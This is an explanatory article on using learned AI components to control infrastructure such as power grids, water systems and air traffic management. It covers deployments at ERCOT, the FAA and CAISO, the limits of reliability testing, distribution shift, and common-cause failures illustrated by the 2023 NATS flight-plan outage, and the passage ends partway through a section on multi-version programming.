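# AI-Driven Control of Infrastructure: Why Failures Are Hard to Predict and How to Design for Safe Shutdown

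## How infrastructure is controlled and where learned software is used

Power grids, water systems, railways and air traffic management all run on software that monitors physical processes and helps control them. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and signals, operational technology. For most of this software's history, people wrote its rules by hand, such as "if the pressure rises above this value, open that valve". Utilities and government agencies are now adding learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Most of the safety questions about learned components are ones engineers have long asked about control software: how often it fails, whether one fault sets off others, and what happens to the physical process when somebody switches it off. The answers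 depend heavily on where a component sits in a control system and what it may do without a person's approval.

### A control loop

In closed-loop control, software measures a process and acts on it without waiting for a person to approve each action. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level, and a controller, usually a small industrial computer, starts a pump when the level falls to 3 metres and stops it at 4. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and the tank with the water flowing through it is the process. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

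Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and a rim at 5 metres, the town draws 150 cubic metres an hour, and the pump delivers 250. The level then rises by 1 metre an hour while the pump is on. If the sensor sticks at 3.5 metres during that time, the controller keeps receiving a reading within its limits and leaves the pump on, so the tank overflows an hour and a half later. The time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody intervenes is called the process safety time. An operator who checks the tank once an hour would probably catch this fault. On a power grid, the process safety time can be a few seconds or less, which is too short for a person to intervene.

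Note that the controller followed its rules perfectly throughout. A learned controller fed by the same stuck sensor could flood the same street.

### From the pump to the head office

A utility runs many of these loops, with other software layered above them. The Purdue Model, the usual way to describe these layers, sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with domestic and foreign partner agencies, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

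| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
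| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, operations support | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and software agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data |

In the water example, the pump controller sits at level 1, the operator's screen at level 2, the record of past tank levels at level 3, and the billing department near the top. At higher levels, the software generally has more time to produce an answer, and its output passes through more people before a valve moves. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

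The direction of data flow matters as much as the level. If a model receives measurements from the plant but cannot send anything back, it cannot move a valve, however wrong its output. The output affects the plant only if someone reads it and acts on it.

### Words for what happens after a fault

A safe state is a condition that a system can reach and hold without unacceptable harm. Holding it is often harder than reaching it. Stopping the pump prevents a flood, but with 3 metres of water in the tank, the town has only two hours' supply, so "pump off" is a safe state only if the repair takes less than two hours.

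A fail-safe system enters a safe state when a fault occurs, usually by stopping. Railway signalling is the classic example. When the circuit that detects trains loses current, the signal turns red.

Some systems are fail-operational, meaning they must keep performing their essential function after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Air traffic control must work this way because aircraft already in the air have to be kept apart until they land.

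In degraded mode, a system keeps operating at lower capacity or with fewer functions. For example, air traffic controllers who lose their radar picture can put more distance between aircraft and accept fewer of them. This works as long as the number of aircraft also falls.

### Forecasting, advising, controlling

A learned component can be used for forecasting, advising or closed-loop control. In forecasting, it estimates a quantity, such as tomorrow's water demand, and someone else decides how to use the estimate. In advising, it proposes an action, such as filling the tank tonight while electricity is cheap, and a person accepts or rejects it. In closed-loop control, it switches the pump itself, without a person approving each action.

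The same trained model could be used in all three roles. The roles differ in the path from the model's output to the pump, and so in how many chances people have to notice an error. They can also overlap. If other software acts on a forecast automatically, the forecast is part of a closed loop, whatever its label. An operator who accepts every recommendation because there are too many to check also provides little protection against errors. A role is therefore best understood as a description of who has permission to act, which may not match what happens when operators are busy.

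### Forecasts on the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and some 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's August 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describes two learned forecasting tools then in use. One estimates how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, in total and individually. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their demand quickly. Both tools update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

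The tool averages predictions from seven fairly standard models. A separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions, when a grid operator most needs a good forecast and past data are likely to be scarcest. The models only forecast, and their results go to a web-based tool that ERCOT's staff use to spot and analyse problems.

ERCOT's next project shows why the inputs deserve as much suspicion as the models. The company found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data to the program that decides which generators run and at what level. Its existing checks use hand-written rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. That is the stuck water sensor again, in conventional software, at the scale of a state. ERCOT was developing a learned detector for such errors in August 2025. (The review introduces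 anomaly detection as something already deployed, then describes the tool as still in development; the more detailed description is the one to trust.)

ERCOT still listed uses closer to control only as possibilities. It suggests that machine learning might speed up the heavy calculation that looks for a pattern of generation that is both economical and safe for the grid, so that engineers could study more cases in real time. It also suggests that language models might recommend emergency measures to operators, including load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid. ERCOT calls its assessments of the main list preliminary and attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's output.

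### Advice to air traffic managers

The most prominent advisory deployment of 2026 is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a planning tool of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency began using it around Washington, D.C. on 21 September 2026, as Ryan reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (2026). To predict hours or days ahead where congestion will develop, SMART draws on some 200 sources of data, such as the weather, the routes aircraft take, how traffic is moving and how many controllers are on duty.

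*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to apply them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore forecasts and advises, mostly before departure.

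The software comes from Air Space Intelligence, a startup whose earlier product helps airline dispatchers choose routes. In June 2026 the company won a 12-year, $875 million contract over two much larger rivals, Palantir and Thales (Pope, 2026, *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*). The contract covers a larger system for managing traffic flow, and SMART is an enhancement within it, according to the FAA's announcement of the award, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The larger system is to become the technological backbone of the command center, where managers will use it to adjust schedules and routes. Because SMART will be part of that system, it will probably be harder to do without in 2032 than it was in its first autumn.

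Early results are positive but small. The FAA says that SMART has helped it to reroute 180 flights, each of which took about 10 minutes less on average and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days between the launch and the announcement of nationwide use on 10 November. The figures cover only savings and do not include how many recommendations local managers rejected or should have rejected.

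The speed of the expansion drew objections. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout and give details of a planned 90-day evaluation. On day 50, the agency extended SMART to all 22 en route centers, the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes a separate letter in which House Democrats asked the government's auditors to examine the software. They wrote that the front-line safety workforce had little or no input into its development and only limited training. That complaint matters for the software's advisory role because a human check is only about as useful as the person's ability to tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

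After a communications failure halted departures nationwide on 13 November 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use minute by minute, which process radar data and display aircraft positions, as Ryan reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). News Made Clear's *FAA says SMART AI system did not cause US flight ground stop* (2026) attributes a broader statement to the FAA, that SMART does not feed information into the air traffic control system. The two statements agree, but Duffy's is the firmer evidence because News Made Clear uses AI to write its articles.

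If the statements are right, a software fault in SMART cannot corrupt a controller's screen, but it can still send the controller too many aircraft. For example, a bad forecast could lead managers to direct too many flights toward one region, even though the controller there receives no false data. This path to harm is much weaker than a direct connection, because the people in between may catch the error and controllers can refuse or delay traffic. However, a diagram of data links would not show it.

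Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working tool like SMART, though the European air traffic authority Eurocontrol is testing one.

### Outage review in California and the West

Owners of generators and power lines must ask permission before taking them out of service for maintenance. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, handles these requests. It receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and around 3,000 outages are active at any time. Its analysts spend roughly 40 hours of work on each day of outages.

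Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a production system that helps with the review using several AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. One agent writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and past data, with citations. A third monitors critical outages continuously and raises an alert when conditions change. Each night, before the reviewers start work, the system processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. The reviewers keep final authority.

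The agents give advice, and the third gives it fairly close to real time. They are also an example of generative AI in an operational workflow, whereas CISA's overview mostly places language models in office tasks.

Khuhro is a senior executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, and the account reads like a vendor's. It gives figures for speed but omits those a safety engineer would ask for first: how many dangerous combinations of outages the agents failed to flag, and how often reviewers overruled them. When someone raised missed events at the conference panel where CAISO presented the work, the panel recommended benchmarking the tools against classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. These are sensible measures, but relying on reviewers assumes that someone who has just read a clean report will still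 look for what it left out.

### Closed-loop control

There are few documented examples of learned software controlling equipment without human approval. The closest in CISA's overview is at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing and maintaining a known safe state. These models classify current readings as, for example, normal or abnormal. If the controller then opens a breaker based on that classification without human approval, a learned component is in the control loop. CISA describes this kind of product but names no installation. It also expects manufacturers to sell more devices with AI features for modifying control, so these products are likely to become more common.

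Water utilities could use learned components in any of the three roles, and the tank example shows that the technical differences between the roles are small. A demand model that gives a planner a forecast each morning becomes a controller if the utility connects its output to the pump.

Operators have ordinary engineering reasons to be cautious about letting AI control equipment directly. A control loop has to act within a fixed time, and an AI system may miss that deadline. Such a delay is a serious problem for a breaker but hardly matters for a maintenance forecast. Engineers also struggle to determine why a model produced a given output, which slows repair after a fault. The CISA guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

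Learned closed-loop control of infrastructure has few recorded incidents, but this is weak evidence of safety because it has seen so little use. The deployments at ERCOT, the FAA and CAISO forecast and advise, so years of trouble-free service from them would not show how a learned controller behaves when it acts alone. For now, the better evidence comes from conventional control software, which has been in use for decades, but each lesson from it needs checking before it is applied to a component that learned its behaviour from data.

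### Three ways to depend on a component

Whether people can safely switch a component off depends on what they have come to rely on it for.

People may rely on the function itself. Without the pump controller, the tank runs dry in a few hours unless somebody works the pump by hand. This dependence exists from the first day and is easy to identify by asking what would stop if the system were removed. Dependence on SMART is low in this sense, at least for now, because FAA staff managed the country's traffic without it until September 2026 and presumably still could.

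They may also rely on extra capacity that the component makes possible, which is much easier to miss. The FAA's existing practice is to block off storms as large rectangles of airspace, although storms are irregular and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. SMART is meant to let planners use those gaps. In an invented example, a region can take 100 flights an hour around the rectangles and 115 through the gaps. At first the additional 15 are slack, and passengers notice only shorter delays. Then airlines schedule 115 flights an hour. If SMART later fails on a stormy day, the old method still works, but it can handle only 100 of them.

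The growth in that example is planned. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and advanced air mobility aircraft, such as air taxis, among the tool's benefits. This doesn't make the tool a bad idea, because the FAA can hold flights at the gate. Most of a shortfall would then cause delay rather than danger, provided that managers notice it before the aircraft take off. But switching SMART off will become more disruptive as schedules fill, even if the software stays the same.

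CAISO's outage review could go the same way. While the analysts who did 40 hours of work per outage day are still there, losing the agents would only slow the morning's work. If the number of requests doubles, or the team shrinks because the nightly report is so good, the remaining analysts would not have time to do the review themselves. Khuhro's account gives no sign that CAISO has cut staff, so this is a possibility to watch for rather than a finding.

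The remaining kind of dependence comes from lost skills, since staff who rely on a tool for long enough may fall out of practice and become unable to run the plant without it. Like dependence on capacity, this builds up gradually and can happen even if the tool controls nothing. An advisory tool that is easy to remove at first can be very hard to remove some years later, once schedules are fuller and a generation of staff has never worked without it, even though a human must still approve each recommendation.

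## Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The more people depend on a component, the more they need to know how often it will fail. Engineers can measure this by running the component and counting failures, which works well for pumps. It also works for software, but only when the failure rate is high enough to measure in a practical amount of time. A few years of testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, but supporting a claim of one in a billion hours, the level required in aviation, would take roughly 300,000 years.

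### Faults that are there from the first day

Pump bearings wear out, so an engineer can run fifty of them until they fail, plot their lifetimes and estimate when a new one will need replacing. Extra load makes them fail sooner and shortens the test.

Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a software fault is present throughout a system's life. An input that triggers the fault causes the same failure every time the program's memory holds the same values. The randomness comes from which inputs the program receives.

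Suppose the tank controller mishandles a reading of exactly 4.00 metres if it arrives at the same instant as a manual command from the operator. In a town where the operators never touch the pump, the controller never fails, but in the next town, where they take over by hand every evening, it floods the street within a month. The same program can therefore have completely different failure rates under different conditions.

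Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They add that software usually fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. Testers therefore can't shorten a test by increasing the load, as they can with a bearing. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year.

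### Too many states to try

If failures are repeatable, testers could in principle try every input. But a controller with three sensors, each of which can deliver 65,536 different values, has about 280 trillion possible input combinations. At ten tests a second, trying them all would take about 900,000 years. Testers would also have to account for the program's memory, because a controller's response to a reading often depends on what happened before it, such as whether the pump was already on or an operator had just silenced an alarm.

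Timing greatly increases the number of cases to test. A control program reads sensors, refreshes the operator's screen and writes to a log, and the processor switches between these jobs at moments that depend on when messages arrive. Two jobs of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion different orders. If one of those orders corrupts a value, engineers call the fault a race condition. The fault is repeatable in principle, but it may appear once and then not again for years because nobody can recreate the exact timing.

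In practice, testers group similar inputs and try a few from each group. This finds most of the bugs but doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause failures, which has to be estimated statistically.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for one hour without failing is about 1 − p, and for T hours the chance is about (1 − p)^T, which is very close to e^(−pT) when p is small.

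Now suppose that the program has run for T hours without failing, and its owner wants to claim that the rate is below p. If the true rate were p or worse, a run this clean would have a probability of at most e^(−pT). To make the claim with 95% confidence, the owner needs that probability to be 5% or less:

e^(−pT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
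|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These figures are minimums because they assume that no failures occur during testing. A single failure raises the amount of testing required to about 4.7/p. If the programmers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking, testing must start again from zero.

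The last column can also mislead. A thousand controllers can accumulate 30,000 test hours in 30 hours, but if they all run in the same mild weather, the test provides no evidence about storms. The formula only works if the test hours are a fair sample of the hours in which people will use the program.

A moderate failure rate may also be too high when many copies of a controller are in use. If a utility installs 1,000 controllers that each fail once in 10,000 hours, one of them fails every ten hours on average.

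### The case against very low claims

Littlewood and Strigini explain the reasoning behind a target of one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They also mention a key computer for American air traffic control that is allowed 3 seconds of downtime a year.

Butler and Finelli considered a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

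Fixing the bugs found in testing improves a program, but progress slows because testers find the frequent bugs first and are left with the rare ones. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures only 3.6-fold.

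Butler and Finelli acknowledge that the argument is weaker for slow systems, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs. If a program makes one decision a day and a tester can run ten decisions a second, testing to the same target would in theory take 1.3 years. Few control loops are that slow, but systems that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown system of a reactor, come closer to this case than a flight-control computer does.

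Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free run should lead someone to expect. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

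An observer who starts with a strong opinion can conclude more, but most of that conclusion comes from the opinion rather than the test. For example, an observer might conclude after 1,000 hours without a failure that a program has an even chance of running a million hours without one. With one set of starting beliefs that leads to this conclusion, the observer would already have put the chance at 46% before the first test.

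A team might well build extremely reliable software, but on this argument it would not know it had done so until the program had been in service for a very long time. Even then, the record can be misleading. Bell's telephone switches reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### Ways around the bound

A mathematical proof covers every input, so the 3/p arithmetic does not apply to it. Engineers write down what the program must do, and a checker confirms that the code does it in all cases. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini worried that proofs could contain mistakes, which matters much less now that computers can check them. Their other objection, that a proof is about a written description of the program and its surroundings, still stands. Even if an engineer proves that the tank controller stops the pump whenever the reading reaches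 4 metres, the street will flood if the sensor sticks at 3.5.

Timing needs a separate proof, which some hardware makes impossible. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Kästner (2015) concedes that some processors allow no guaranteed limit on how long a program will take. Kästner recommends buying a processor with predictable timing instead of relying on statistics. This seems right for new equipment, but it doesn't help a utility whose substations already contain unpredictable processors.

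Prior evidence, such as the supplier's record, can also support a stronger claim, but it helps less than one might hope. Suppose a supplier has delivered ten systems and all ten met their targets. For an observer who started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of 11 in 12 that the next one will too. That is a good reason to choose the supplier, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is too high to justify skipping the tests.

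Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to combine such beliefs with test results. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with them. Suppose design reviews have left an assessor 80% sure that a program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and the assessor wants to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. The worst case puts 80% probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, which tests are slow to expose. About 1,730 failure-free demands then give 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure bound. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs about 3,270, which is more than the bound requires.

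Claims of very low failure rates based on testing are fragile. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that every additional failure greatly increases the testing needed, and that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, good test results eventually lower it further. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when logs count a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can end up with a dangerously optimistic figure.

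Simulation can make very long tests much faster. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, can simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test oracle, the software that decides if each answer was right, is correct. If the simulator's programmers never thought of a stuck sensor, for example, the simulation won't test how the system handles one, however many hours it runs.

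Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini, who reject a single numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are far easier to check than an air traffic network. The practical answer is to design systems that don't depend on software having a very low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the protection had to come from separate equipment, which helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the software.

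### What changes with a learned component

All of this assumes that a tester can recognise a failure. With the tank controller this is easy, because somebody wrote down what the pump should do at every water level. People often train a model because nobody could write such rules. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers cannot completely specify the behaviour of these systems at the model level. Formal verification also scales badly to large neural networks, and a model's good benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves safely. Engineers can still specify outcomes, such as "no voltage outside these limits". The Simplex architecture, which keeps a simple verified controller ready to take over, relies on such specifications.

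Testing is also difficult because a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. This happens in conventional programs too, and the pump controller behaves differently at 2.99 and 3.01 metres. A tester can find that threshold in the code and test both sides of it, but a neural network's thresholds aren't written in its code. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes two attacks on a learned voltage controller in a simulated distribution network, both of which altered the controller's voltage readings within a fixed limit. The cruder attack pushed more than 92% of the altered readings to the limit, yet the more carefully targeted one caused substantially more voltage violations. Adding random noise to the readings is therefore a poor substitute for searching for the harmful combinations. However, ordinary sensor errors aren't chosen to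 cause violations, so the result bears more on security than on everyday failure rates.

### Outside the training conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned component was trained on and those it meets in use. It undermines the assumption that past hours are a fair sample of future ones. Power grids, for example, change constantly, as CAISO's daily stream of outage requests shows. Hand-written software has this problem too, as the two towns with the same controller showed, but a rule such as "stop the pump at 4 metres" means the same thing in an unprecedented flood, while a model's output there is an extrapolation.

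de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, measured the effect on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. Their controllers relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects inside a substation. The researchers, two of whom work for the Dutch grid operator TenneT, trained neural networks to imitate slower expert programs that search for a good action by simulation. The training data covered the intact grid and six versions with one line out of service. The test then took out two other lines, one at a time.

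They compared a plain neural network with a graph network, whose structure follows the grid's connections. For comparison, they also trained graph networks on the two unfamiliar outages. In the simulated operation, random outages occurred twice a day, and a day counted as complete if the grid could keep delivering enough power.

| | Plain network | Graph network | Graph network trained on the unfamiliar outages |
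|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the expert, familiar grids | 76.6% | 78.5% | – |
| Choices matching the expert, unfamiliar outages | 34.7% | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Days completed, familiar outages | 86.3% | 87.8% | – |
| Days completed, unfamiliar outages | 83.7% | 88.0% | 92.7% |

The plain network's accuracy fell sharply, but it completed nearly as many days as before. One reason is that no specification defines the correct action, and several are often acceptable, so a choice that differs from the expert's need not be wrong. Another reason is that the unfamiliar outages were milder. A controller that did nothing completed 46.6% of days with the familiar outages and 54.2% with the unfamiliar ones.

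The fairest comparison is therefore between the two graph networks in the last row. The network trained on these outages failed on 7.3% of days, compared with 12.0% for the one trained without them. No amount of testing on familiar outages would have exposed that gap. On a grid with 20 lines, testers can try every single-line outage and all 190 pairs, but a grid with 1,000 lines has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

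A small simulated grid can't supply failure rates for a real one, but the direction of the result is more widely useful. So is a problem found in models that calculate grid conditions rather than control them. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, note that such models return an answer with no estimate of its error. One model they tested ignores the electrical properties of a line, so its answer stayed exactly the same when they made 12 lines six times longer. The model went from five times more accurate than a standard approximation to 1.8 times worse, without any warning.

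Broader training helps controllers cope with changed conditions. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a signal controller for one simulated intersection. When trained on a single traffic pattern and tested on very different traffic, it caused longer delays than a conventional controller on some movements. A version trained on three patterns did better than the conventional controller on most movements in the same test.

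### Retraining and the record

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on the new conditions, and the last column of the grid results shows that this works. But a retrained model is a different program, so the old model's failure-free hours can't be counted toward the new model's test record.

How much past evidence still counts after a system changes depends on what people can show about the change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists retraining among the changes that put past evidence in doubt. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to analyse a milder change, in which a self-driving car keeps the same software and only the season changes. In this example, an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter count for only about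 120 in summer. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work. According to Salako and Muhammad, related methods do carry evidence over to a changed vehicle, but they assume that the change was an improvement, which is uncertain after retraining.

A controller retrained every month runs for about 730 hours per version. If none of the old record counts, the zero-failure bound supports a claim of no better than one failure in 240 hours. Running a thousand copies would improve this to one in 240,000 hours, again provided that they meet a fair sample of conditions within the month. An owner who first tries each new version on part of the fleet limits the damage from a bad one but collects those hours more slowly.

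## Why a second copy often fails with the first

Testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands or, with longer testing, one in 10,000. An engineer who needs a lower rate usually adds a second channel, a separate path from sensor to actuator that can do the job alone. If each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. A third such channel would lower that to once in a billion, without the 3 billion failure-free demands that a direct test would take.

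Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities works only if a failure in one doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Suppose the water utility adds a second pump controller and wires it to the existing level sensor. When the sensor sticks at 3.5 metres, both controllers leave the pump on, and the tank overflows as before. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for the same reason. The cause may be a failed sensor or power supply that both channels use, a flood in their room, a technician who makes the same mistake on both, or a shared design fault.

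### The beta factor

The beta-factor model adds such failures to the arithmetic with a single extra number. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p on a demand, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is one in 1,000 and β is 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The pair then fails about once in 20,000 demands, roughly fifty times as often as it would if the two copies failed independently.

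| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 5% | 20,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 100% | 1,000 demands |

Even when β is 1%, shared causes account for most joint failures, so a second channel can't improve reliability by more than a factor of 1/β, or 20 when β is 5%. A third channel hardly helps, because in this model a shared cause disables it too. Separating the channels helps more, since cutting β from 5% to 1% makes joint failures between four and five times rarer.

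Engineers estimate β from the failure records of similar equipment or from a checklist of how well the channels are separated. For two pumps with separate motors, it may be a few percent. Two copies of the same program contain the same design faults, and an input that triggers a fault in one will usually trigger it in the other. For most software faults, β is close to 100%, so the second copy adds almost no protection against them. Faults that depend on exact timing are a partial exception, because two copies are seldom perfectly synchronized.

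### The UK flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that runs Britain's en route air traffic control, had two copies of the system that processes flight plans. On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, both stopped within about 20 seconds. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs what happened.

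An airline files a flight plan as a list of waypoints, which are named points along the route. Eurocontrol converts the plan into a European format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries concerned. The British program then works out where the aircraft enters and leaves UK airspace, and passes the stretch in between to the controllers' system.

At 08:32 the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It found the entry point and searched for an exit. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The program found DVL in the original plan and accepted the match, but that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

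The program calculated that the aircraft would leave the UK before entering it. It generated a critical exception, disconnected from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. Its designers had intended this response to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over at once, processed the same flight plan through the same steps and stopped in the same way.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran identical software on identical hardware. The separation protected against a fire or a failed power supply. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. This fault was in the program's logic, so both systems had it and β was 100%.

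Restarting the program didn't help either, because a restarted program is in effect another copy. The message system that fed the program kept each plan in a queue until the program confirmed that it had finished with that plan. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the queue delivered the Los Angeles plan again and the program stopped. NATS contacted the supplier after more than four hours. The supplier's engineers, who understood how the two systems interacted, estimate that they worked out within 30 minutes that the plan had to be moved out of the queue.

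Controllers could continue at first because their system stores flight data four hours ahead. But stored plans go out of date as aircraft change speed and route, and staff had to enter the changes by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the program handles some 800 in a busy hour. NATS limited traffic across UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60, and then to 30 from 13:00. The stored data ran out at 12:32. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

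The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. Manual entry, the only backup that did not share the program's fault, kept traffic safe but at less than a tenth of the usual capacity.

NATS defended the decision to stop, arguing that the program could not determine whether one plan was bad or many. The CAA panel still thought the design should have set aside the plan that caused the problem. The supplier conceded, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the primary system.

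The program had processed more than 15 million plans, none of which contained this combination of waypoints. By the zero-failure bound, that record supports a claim of at most one such failure in 5 million plans, and an identical backup could not strengthen that claim. NATS uses differing software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said the cost of developing and checking it was the main obstacle to wider use. It is hard to say whether a differently written program would have coped. NATS's design document mentioned duplicate waypoints, but the supplier's programmers missed the requirement while writing code that proved more complex than they had expected, and another team might have missed it too.

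### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how often programmers working separately make mistakes at the same point. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

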